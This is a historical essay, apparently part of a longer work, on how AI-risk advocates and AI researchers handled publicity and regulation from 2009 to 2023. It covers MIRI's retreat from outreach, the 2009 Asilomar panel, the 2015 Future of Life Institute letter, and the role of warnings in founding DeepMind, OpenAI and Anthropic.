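MIRI, as the Institute was called by then, also tried to find out how governments would behave. In MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Muehlhauser summarized early findings by Jonah Sinick, whom he had asked to study how policymakers had dealt with comparable dangers. They looked for cases with six features:

- The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
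- The world has little experience of it.
- A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
- Preparing for it may take a lot of careful work.
- Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Most of the cases were poor matches. Climate change mainly threatens poor people in poor countries, so policymakers have less personal reason to prevent it. Smallpox had existed for millennia before the campaign to eradicate it. The highest estimate of losses from solar storms was $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion.

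The financial crisis was the most useful case, though Sinick's impressions came from a single book by the economist Alan Blinder. Regulators and bankers had been overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, and senior officials had ignored warnings from the regulator Brooksley Born about excessive borrowing. No agency had been responsible for some of the risks. Sinick considered this a "small but significant" challenge to the view that policymakers would deal successfully with AI. He had looked only briefly at the Cuban missile crisis and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He thought leaders had made many poor decisions in the missile crisis but may have acted surprisingly fast on the chemicals.

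These findings were published in September 2013, so they cannot have caused MIRI's decision to reduce outreach, which it had announced that April. They also concern a different danger from the one in the backfire argument. In Sinick's clearest case, someone warned the authorities and they did nothing. A person who expects that to happen again might warn them more forcefully, or might give up on them and try to solve the problem without their help.

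Muehlhauser and Sinick also listed molecular nanotechnology among the cases they had not yet investigated. Evidently nobody at MIRI had yet studied what that field implied about governments. This makes it less likely that the grey goo scare was an established reason for MIRI to avoid politics.

### Why outreach shrank

The Institute sold the Summit in December 2012 to Singularity University, a separate organization with a similar name, and put most of the proceeds into a fund for a future Friendly AI team. A new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the Institute's training courses. Muehlhauser announced in a newsletter that the movement was large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the Institute could afford to hire them. According to the same newsletter, Bill Hibbard, the Institute's earlier critic from Wisconsin, had become a research associate and had won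 its $1,000 prize for a paper on preventing unintended behaviour in AI. The Institute could apparently work with someone who had wanted a political movement and regulation.

The Institute changed its name as a condition of the sale, which MIRI (2013) said it had agreed to in order to avoid confusion between the two organizations. In the Institute's market research, researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". At least one reader suspected that the old name had simply become embarrassing. The sale is enough to explain why the Institute dropped the old name, but a wish to look respectable clearly influenced its choice of the new one.

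In April MIRI (2013) announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It said it was reducing outreach because it was not clear that more would add much, and because FHI at Oxford and a new centre for existential risk at Cambridge were doing more of it, with a prestige that MIRI could not match. The second reason is hard to reconcile with a fear of publicity, because staff who thought public attention to AI was dangerous should have been alarmed that two famous universities were attracting more of it.

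MIRI chose mathematics mostly for reasons of money and skills. Few people could do good strategic research, and MIRI found such research hard to buy. Yudkowsky had done more of the technical work than anyone else, and a small workshop cost only about $5,000. Mathematicians could also take an interest in a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's opinions about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

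In October 2013, Karnofsky and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic) questioned the new strategy. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky began by saying that civilization did not seem to be solving the friendliness problem and he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope that MIRI could approach some AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its system safe. He thought the project's developers would need to have taken safety seriously from the start.

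Muehlhauser's reasons were more varied. He thought only people trying to design a Friendly AI could answer some strategic questions. He also wanted the cleverest people in the world to work on the problem, and technical research attracted them more easily. Neither man mentioned a backlash when he explained his reasons. Steinhardt pointed out that if developers had to build safety into AI from the beginning, MIRI would need less technical work but much more outreach, since it would have to convince them early.

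### Fears that left no record

The staff may have been more afraid than these documents suggest. As Tomasik noticed, the people most afraid of discussing a subject write the least about it. Critch and Yudkowsky's recollections from 2021 concern only the sensitive question of whose values an AI would serve, but they show that some caution went unrecorded at the time. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument may also have become so familiar that nobody felt a need to repeat it.

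In documents from 2010 to 2013, the institute's staff openly discussed awkward subjects such as arms races, dangerous knowledge and their own incompetence, and they published much of this themselves. When they discussed laws, they mostly wrote that a ban would fail, that Congress would not listen or that they did not yet know what to recommend. Fear of a backlash probably made some of them less keen to look for a workable policy, but there is no sign that any of them had one and kept quiet about it.

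MIRI has since reversed its decision on outreach. On its *Take Action* page, it asks supporters to start conversations about the danger of extinction, on the grounds that leaders respond to their constituents and will pay more attention to AI if the public demands it. People who had thought in 2013 that more outreach would achieve little only had to revise their estimate of who would listen, a much smaller change of mind than people who had thought public alarm was itself dangerous would have had to make.

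## Two closed meetings of AI researchers, 2009 and 2015

MIRI's staff were mostly outsiders to the AI profession. Researchers inside it had their own reason to fear public alarm, because frightened people might turn against their field. They discussed this at private meetings in 2009 and 2015. At the first, they decided to reassure the public. In 2015, many leading researchers, including several from the 2009 meeting, signed a letter calling for work on AI safety.

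### The 2009 panel

In 2008, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired a panel of 25, none of whom worked for the Singularity Institute or FHI. Public fear was part of the panel's terms of reference, in which AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz felt that AAAI would have to make a statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati", whose ideas he compared to the Christian belief in the Rapture.

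Nineteen of the panellists met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety guidelines for recombining DNA, after halting some of their experiments. The AAAI chairs liked the association with responsible science but saw no further similarity between the meetings. Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists had faced urgent developments, whereas AI scientists were somewhat disappointed by their field's slow progress.

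Their interim report, published that August, records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel's group on long-term concerns suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and directing attention to nearer problems. Other groups looked at some of these, including privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability for autonomous machines' mistakes. The panel did want more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also thought that somebody should define "intelligence explosion" better and study how likely one was. It was odd to recommend reassuring the public before anyone had done that work.

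David McAllester, who chaired the group on long-term concerns, was less comfortable than the group's summary suggests. In *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts a chat with McAllester, who thought computers might outthink humans within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually.

The private meeting was held partly to calm the public, but it led to an alarming headline on the front page of the *New York Times*. Fortnow complained that the story read a bit like bad science fiction. It opened with a robot that could recharge itself, unstoppable computer viruses and armed drones, then described scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating limits on research. It mentioned only later that the scientists had generally discounted superintelligence.

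Some of the scientists quoted in the article wanted more public discussion. Paul Berg, who had organized the 1975 meeting, advised researchers to talk to the public early, before the two sides became entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. Tom Mitchell, a panellist from Carnegie Mellon University, said the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the collection of personal data.

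Horvitz later persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI, with a new report every five years. In a memo setting out its topics, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), he asked how anxiety about losing control might "lead to a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". He thought people were already dying because hospitals and others adopted AI too slowly, and that such delays would probably continue to matter more than the dangers some people feared. He still wanted researchers to study loss of control, partly because "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

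Like Max More in his reply to Joy, Horvitz was worried about losing the technology's benefits. His memo does not make the backfire argument.

### The publicity of 2014

The physicist Max Tegmark knew several AI researchers who were privately worried. Tegmark (2017) recalls in *Life 3.0* that many of them hesitated to speak for fear of seeming like "alarmist technophobes", although he names nobody and was writing a few years afterwards.

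In the spring of 2014 Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI). About thirty people attended its first meeting and agreed that the initial major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. The physicist Frank Wilczek suggested an opinion article that would make the subject harder to ignore. He and Tegmark wrote it with Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned it down, but the *Huffington Post* put it at the top of its front page. Tegmark was delighted, and credits the article with starting a wave of coverage that lasted all year. FLI sought publicity at first and later became careful about its tone.

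Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year and warned, among other things, that governments might race to build AGI. *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, in Physics Today, quotes the best-known warnings. Hawking said that AI might finish humanity off, and Elon Musk thought it could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October Musk told an MIT audience that AI developers were "summoning the demon" and that he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight. Bill Gates soon joined them, saying, "I don't understand why some people are not concerned" (Markoff, 2015, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*).

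Many AI researchers objected. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu and a member of the 2009 panel, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. WIRED's *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job* (2015) reports that he called superintelligence a distraction from serious issues and worried more about robot truck drivers. He also told Tegmark that such fears could slow AI down. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Tegmark that human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark asked whether he was 99 per cent sure, Brooks answered, "No wimpy 99%. 100%." Nobody could have justified that much certainty in 2014, and AI's progress since then has made it look even less justified.

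Others questioned the motives behind the warnings. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had served on the 2009 panel, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, said the argument was really about religion. But a belief held for quasi-religious reasons can still be true, so neither remark shows that the danger was imaginary.

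Google co-founder Larry Page came closest to arguing that alarm about AI would backfire. Over cocktails at a party in July 2015, he argued with Musk into the early hours. Tegmark, who was there, recalls that Page's main concerns were that "AI paranoia" would delay a future of digital life, which Page wanted, or would lead the military to take over AI. Someone who cared only about safety could share the worry about the military. But Page was also protecting a business, and this account relies on Tegmark's memory.

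### A beach resort without reporters

FLI next set out to bring leading AI researchers together with the people who were worried. Tegmark expected the researchers to be reluctant to attend a meeting on a controversial subject, especially one run by outsiders they didn't know. He and his colleagues therefore kept reporters out, chose a beach resort in Puerto Rico in January, and charged nothing, since Tallinn paid. Nobody could share what a participant had said without permission. They gave the conference the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tegmark thought the most important step was recruiting Russell, who helped them add other leaders of the field to the organizing committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz, Selman, all three founders of DeepMind and Google's director of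 research, Peter Norvig, among the organizers.

About 80 people came, including Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, who had quarrelled over AI regulation in 2003. The programme gave sceptics many topics to discuss other than human extinction. The participants spent Saturday afternoon on jobs and the economy, Sunday morning on how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and Monday on law. They did not discuss the intelligence explosion until late on Sunday, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

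The organizers were careful mainly about what they published afterwards, and the talks themselves were not especially restrained. According to *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015), Musk spoke about an intelligence explosion, and Tallinn described watching a DeepMind program master the arcade game *Breakout*. Tallinn had admired it, but also felt he was seeing "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin".

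On 11 January they released an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It calls AI's potential benefits huge, suggests that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and recommends research on "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". It also says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction or ask for a law, a pause or a limit on any kind of research. A longer attached document listed research topics, including superintelligence.

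The open letter's first signatories included more than 70 scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, the new Cambridge centre for existential risk. Over 8,000 people had signed by the time FLI drew up its list of prominent signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. At least eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel are also on the list, including Etzioni, who had mocked the fear of intelligent machines. AAAI later printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine.

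The people behind the letter wanted different things from it. Selman told Popular Science that they meant it to calm hysteria in the press, and that a takeover by AI was "not that big of a worry for us" (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. Musk thought civilization might never recover from some possible outcomes, but he could sign the same text because it did not say how serious the pitfalls were.

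### Musk's ten million dollars

A few days after the letter appeared, Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that nearly 300 teams applied. In July FLI chose 37 of them to share about $7 million over up to three years, and kept $4 million of the programme's money for later. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015) reports that Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the July grants.

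The largest award, about $1.5 million according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), went to a new Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy research. Three teams studied how an AI could learn what people want by watching them. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant to study how to align superintelligent systems with human values. Manuela Veloso and Tom Dietterich, both members of the 2009 panel, won grants for making AI systems explain their decisions and notice when they were failing in an unfamiliar situation.

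The sums were small by the standards of AI as a whole, but the July grants came to about four times what FHI and MIRI together had spent the year before. Open Philanthropy regarded the programme as the first to explicitly offer mainstream academics money for AI safety work. Professors could now work on the subject with a respectable grant and well-known colleagues, so the researchers whom Tegmark had described as afraid to speak had less reason to worry.

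### Robot headlines and a Luddite Award

The letter's careful wording did not prevent alarming coverage. CNET reported that the signatories had pledged to keep AI from growing "beyond humanity's control", in a story reprinted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay for the website Edge, Tegmark (2015) complained that within a day journalists had called the letter "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising. Krakovna was also alarmed.

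*Popular Science* accused other journalists of lying about a dryly worded letter. When Musk announced his donation, the magazine had to add an update admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Reporters had exaggerated the letter, but they were right to suspect that some of its backers were more frightened than its text suggested.

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, invited the public to vote on its annual Luddite Award for the year's worst enemy of innovation. The ten nominees included "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, campaigners against killer robots, and states that had banned red-light cameras (ITIF 2015). The alarmists won in January with 27 per cent of the vote.

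ITIF (2016) announced the result with quotes from its president, Robert Atkinson, who did not think Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite. He called them pioneers but accused them of giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse. He expected doomsday talk to scare policymakers and the public, which would erode support for research and adoption. He also found it ironic that Musk, who invested so heavily in AI, talked about summoning demons.

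ITIF's announcement cites Musk's demon remark and does not mention FLI's letter, so the award is better evidence of a backlash against the publicity of 2014 than against the Puerto Rico meeting. Gizmodo objected to the nomination, which it connected with the letter. If that connection was right, ITIF had mocked a statement that was signed by the heads of several AI laboratories and asked only for more research. An online poll with ten options decided the award, and most voters chose another nominee. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, on a blog of the main computer scientists' association, called the exercise dumb. People who had feared that AI risk would earn the Luddite label were right, but by then the label did little harm to people with Musk's money and Hawking's reputation.

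### Agreement on research, silence on regulation

The Future of Life Institute regarded its approach as a success. Its *2015 a year in review* claims that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end.

Restraint probably helped. Researchers who feared looking like technophobes could attend without reporters watching, and could sign a text that would not embarrass them. But they had also changed their minds for other reasons. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the conference, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had found outsiders' warnings "too alarmist" and had seen no great urgency. He attributed the change since then mainly to technical progress. After more than 50 years, machines were finally starting to see and hear, so researchers could use many older methods that had assumed such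 input. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on a scale new to the field. A conference with the same tactful title would probably have achieved much less in 2009.

The loud warnings also helped by making the subject hard to ignore, and Musk, who gave the loudest, paid for most of the research. The careful 2015 meeting therefore doesn't show that safety advocates should have avoided publicity altogether.

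The signatories had agreed to very little. Selman acknowledged in his slides that researchers had "no consensus on what should be done" about human-level AI. He thought they might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, would be much harder because they had so many ordinary uses. He thought building safeguards into AI systems was more promising, for example a separate program to monitor the main one. The Monday session on law was mostly about nearer-term questions, such as who should pay when a self-driving car causes an accident.

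FLI was willing to call for a ban when it expected researchers to support one. Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reports that FLI had published another open letter, calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and that thousands of people had signed it. But many of the researchers FLI wanted to win over were trying to build AGI, and few would have signed a call to restrict their own work.

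So the mild wording postponed the argument over regulation. At first this probably did little harm, since nobody in 2015 had a workable law for AGI to propose, and FLI was funding policy research. The disagreement remained in 2023, when Bengio signed FLI's call for a pause and LeCun objected. By then several of the 2015 signatories were running or had founded companies that a strict law could hurt.

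## How warnings about AI helped to found DeepMind and OpenAI

Warnings about AI had already helped DeepMind to raise money for building AGI when researchers signed the Puerto Rico letter in January 2015. By the end of that year, they had also helped to start OpenAI. Technology founders and investors were the first to act, and many of them believed in the danger and concluded that somebody responsible should build AGI before somebody careless did. People who feared strategic attraction had mostly imagined a general or a minister who would hear that AGI was powerful, ignore the danger and order a crash programme.

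### Hassabis, Legg and Thiel's chessboard

Shane Legg, a computer scientist who helped to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", knew the AI risk community before he co-founded DeepMind. The Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his 2008 doctorate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, had decided by the end of his own doctorate that he wanted to build AGI, so he did not get this ambition from people who warned about AI. But he did get useful contacts among them through Legg. *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, describes Legg as his link to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and their circle.

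In 2010 few investors cared about AI, which had disappointed people for half a century. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's largest donor. Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year and knew that Thiel loved chess, so he was delighted to find a chessboard in Thiel's living room. Thiel and his venture capital firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (then about $2.25 million), becoming DeepMind's first major backers. This was about nine times the $250,000 that Thiel gave the Institute around the same time.

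The two men met at the Singularity Summit, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, or at a cocktail party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, according to Metz and colleagues. Both accounts could be roughly right, since Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Summit in San Francisco that August. Either way, the Institute's network connected a company that wanted to build AGI with its first large investor.

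Hassabis, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman believed that they were unusually well placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman saw no contradiction in developing a technology he considered risky. He told Metz and colleagues that the goal was to "mitigate the downsides", not to eliminate such technologies or pause their development.

About two years later, Hassabis passed the warning on to Elon Musk over lunch at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Jaan Tallinn, who gave money to the Singularity Institute, also invested in later rounds, and his fund ended up with about 1 per cent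 of DeepMind.

Hassabis had promised his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its work safe. He changed his mind when large companies began paying enormous sums for AI researchers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million and agreed that nobody would use the technology for military purposes and that an independent board would oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. The founders' decision to take the lower offer is good evidence that their concern was sincere.

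Another review of Mallaby's biography, *Book review*, reports that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind, and the reviewer thinks he may have prompted Google's interest by bragging about his investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page.

### Altman's email of May 2015

Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in a second post he argued that governments should regulate it. He emailed Musk on 25 May, and their correspondence became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

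Altman told Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He said that if somebody was going to build it anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which a nonprofit would own on behalf of the world and which would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied within two hours that this was probably worth a conversation.

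Altman's first step is the infeasibility argument. His second step closely resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 case for "selective support", which had justified the Singularity Institute's plan to build AI. The same reasoning could justify almost any well-funded AGI project whose leaders trusted themselves more than their rivals. People who accept that AGI is extremely dangerous and that nobody can stop it have few options, and building it first is an attractive one for a rich entrepreneur.

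On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The project would aim to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five governors, including Musk, Altman and Bill Gates, would decide.

Altman also mentioned a "regulation letter" that he and Musk had evidently discussed. He wanted to publish it after the laboratory was under way, and said he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter and expected more people to support it after publication. Musk answered, "Agree on all". They therefore put off a public call for regulation even though they had a draft. Altman did not say that the letter would cause a panic or start a race. He seems to have thought that it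 would be more persuasive coming from people who were building AI.

By November they were working out how to govern the laboratory. In an email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring researchers to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Two days later Musk objected to announcing $100 million in funding, because it would sound hopeless compared to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

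### Racing DeepMind

OpenAI began competing with DeepMind for staff on the day it launched, 11 December 2015. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make huge counteroffers to everyone joining the new laboratory. The next day OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016 Musk wrote that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". In the same email, which Internal Tech Emails lists among the documents from the lawsuit, he complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because he believed it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

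On 2 January 2016, soon after OpenAI was founded, a correspondent whose name is redacted in court documents warned Musk that making AI freely available would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. The correspondent recommended Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his colleagues that the essay was about a hard takeoff, in which open research could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's view that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything in the meantime would help with recruitment.

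Sutskever had answered the objection to openness, but the more basic objection was to adding another competitor. In the race model Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published two years earlier, an extra team usually makes disaster more likely, even if that team understands the danger.

The founders soon became suspicious of one another. In September 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They told him it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. Musk left in 2018. OpenAI then needed money and set up a for-profit company, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

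### Musk's account in court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). By that, Page meant someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk also testified that Google at the time had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

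The story about Page cannot be the whole explanation. Metz and colleagues date the insult to Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the outline. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts the quarrel in 2013, which would fit the story better. Musk also needed to persuade the jury that he had founded a charity to protect humanity, while OpenAI's lawyer accused him of "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. Musk and Altman's 2015 emails to each other are better evidence than Musk's testimony because they were written before the two men had a legal dispute. The emails confirm that fear of AI and fear of Google were both motives from the beginning.

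The trial did not settle what OpenAI's founders had promised. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that the jurors unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. He said he would appeal.

### Anthropic

Some of OpenAI's researchers later decided that it was not careful enough. Dario Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's leaders about their strategy in 2013, led OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3 and thought the Microsoft deal was making the company too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Amodei and others asked the board to remove Altman and left when they failed. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists, including seven former OpenAI leaders according to Fortune (2026), founded Anthropic, intending to build AI under much tighter controls. Two years later Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, the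 company to which OpenAI's founders had wanted an alternative.

### "More to accelerate AGI than anyone else"

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many of Altman's colleagues in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this (post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

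Altman was partly teasing a critic, since Yudkowsky had been attacking OpenAI for years. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that its launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that whatever else the people involved had done with their lives was trivial by comparison. On a podcast in the same month as Altman's post, he recalled crying alone late at night after OpenAI's creation. According to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), he had thought, "We will not rise above." He plainly agreed that OpenAI had sped up AGI, and he regarded that as a catastrophe. He didn't address his own part in it in either remark.

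Altman's claim about DeepMind is the best supported, because Metz and colleagues independently report the introduction to Thiel. Altman can speak to his own reasons for founding OpenAI, but Yudkowsky's influence there was less direct. Musk learned about at least one of the dangers from Hassabis, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made the general argument well known by 2015. It would be fairer to credit the wider risk community than Yudkowsky alone.

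Some people in that community had already considered the accusation. In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and accelerate AI overall. Berger was not sure that Nielsen was right, or that the result was clearly bad. But he thought well-meaning efforts to raise awareness of the risks might have done harm, and that effective altruists had not examined this enough. His own organization had a stake in the answer because, according to Timelines, it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, eight times as much as it gave MIRI that year.

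### Would it have happened anyway?

Much of what made AI powerful had nothing to do with the warnings. In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, including Sutskever, published a neural network that recognized ordinary objects with surprising accuracy. They had trained it on two video-game graphics cards. Researchers had known about neural networks for decades, but by then computing had become cheap enough for a small university team to train a large one.

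Baidu immediately offered the three men $12 million, so Hinton decided to hold an auction. DeepMind dropped out early, Microsoft followed, and Google won at $44 million while Baidu was still bidding. Google, Microsoft and Baidu knew without Yudkowsky's help that programs able to recognize pictures or speech would be valuable. Without any warnings about AI, they would still have had big deep-learning laboratories within a few years and kept buying faster chips for them.

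DeepMind is a harder case. Hassabis already wanted to build AGI, and since he spent a year preparing for one investor, he would probably have approached others. But few people were funding such plans in 2010, and the money might have come much later or with a demand for quick profits. Page wanted DeepMind after seeing its program play Atari games, so the company's results attracted Google more than any argument about danger did. If DeepMind had never existed, Google would still have had Hinton's team, though perhaps not a group openly trying to build AGI.

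The warnings probably mattered most to the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman gave two reasons for starting it: AI was coming whatever anyone did, and Google should not develop it first. The second reason makes little sense unless AI is dangerous or gives its owner enormous power. He and Musk might have found another reason, since both liked ambitious projects and Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind. But businessmen with ordinary commercial motives would be unlikely to create a nonprofit laboratory with a promised billion dollars and no product.

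It is less clear how much OpenAI sped up the race. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Google rushed out its own chatbot within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it must already have had most of the technology. But OpenAI had been unusually willing to spend money on ever larger language models, and ChatGPT's success persuaded its competitors to do the same. A reasonable guess is that without OpenAI the race would have started several months to a few years later. Even a one-year delay would matter to people who think researchers need more time to make AI safe.

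Arguably, the warnings also improved the race they helped to start. If AGI was coming anyway, it might be better for the field to be led by people who had at least thought about extinction than by companies or hedge funds that had not. DeepMind's conditions for the sale and Anthropic's founding are some evidence for this. But the argument depends on good intentions surviving competition, and a laboratory can always find a rival to justify going faster. OpenAI is a discouraging example. According to Fortune (2025), Altman was still arguing that year that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would, and that those most mindful of AI's consequences might then lose control of it.

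### An audience with money and engineers

Governments heard some of the same warnings and did much less. Musk testified that he had tried to warn President Obama, but that AI at the time "was not good enough to seem scary smart", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In July 2017 Musk, who was then funding OpenAI, told a meeting of US governors that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes" and asked them to regulate it before it was too late. Less than a week earlier, Sutskever had emailed him about how OpenAI could become dominant, including the advice to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Gregory, in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, blames the race partly on technologists' ambitions and partly on everyone else's "boundless capacity to ignore".

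The people who acted on the warnings in these years were mostly entrepreneurs, investors and AI researchers. This is a problem for the research-first strategy and its talks with selected experts. Frightened voters can write to a legislator, but few of them could start a laboratory as a frightened billionaire can. Anyone who kept quiet in public to avoid attracting people to AGI, while explaining its importance to investors at conferences, was being careful with the public when investors were the greater risk.

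A public campaign would not necessarily have been safer, since Musk and Altman would have heard about that too. By 2015 they had read about AI risk in a bestselling book as well as hearing about it from people they knew. The better lesson is about the options the warnings gave people. The risk community had argued for years that nobody could stop AI and that careful people should therefore reach AGI first. Altman accepted this argument and counted himself among the careful people. A campaign for licences or a treaty would have given worried technologists something else to support, and Altman was willing to publish a letter on regulation.

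Yudkowsky himself turned to the public in February 2023. He told Time (2023) that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but "people listened instead".

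## The public campaigns since 2023: credibility and party politics

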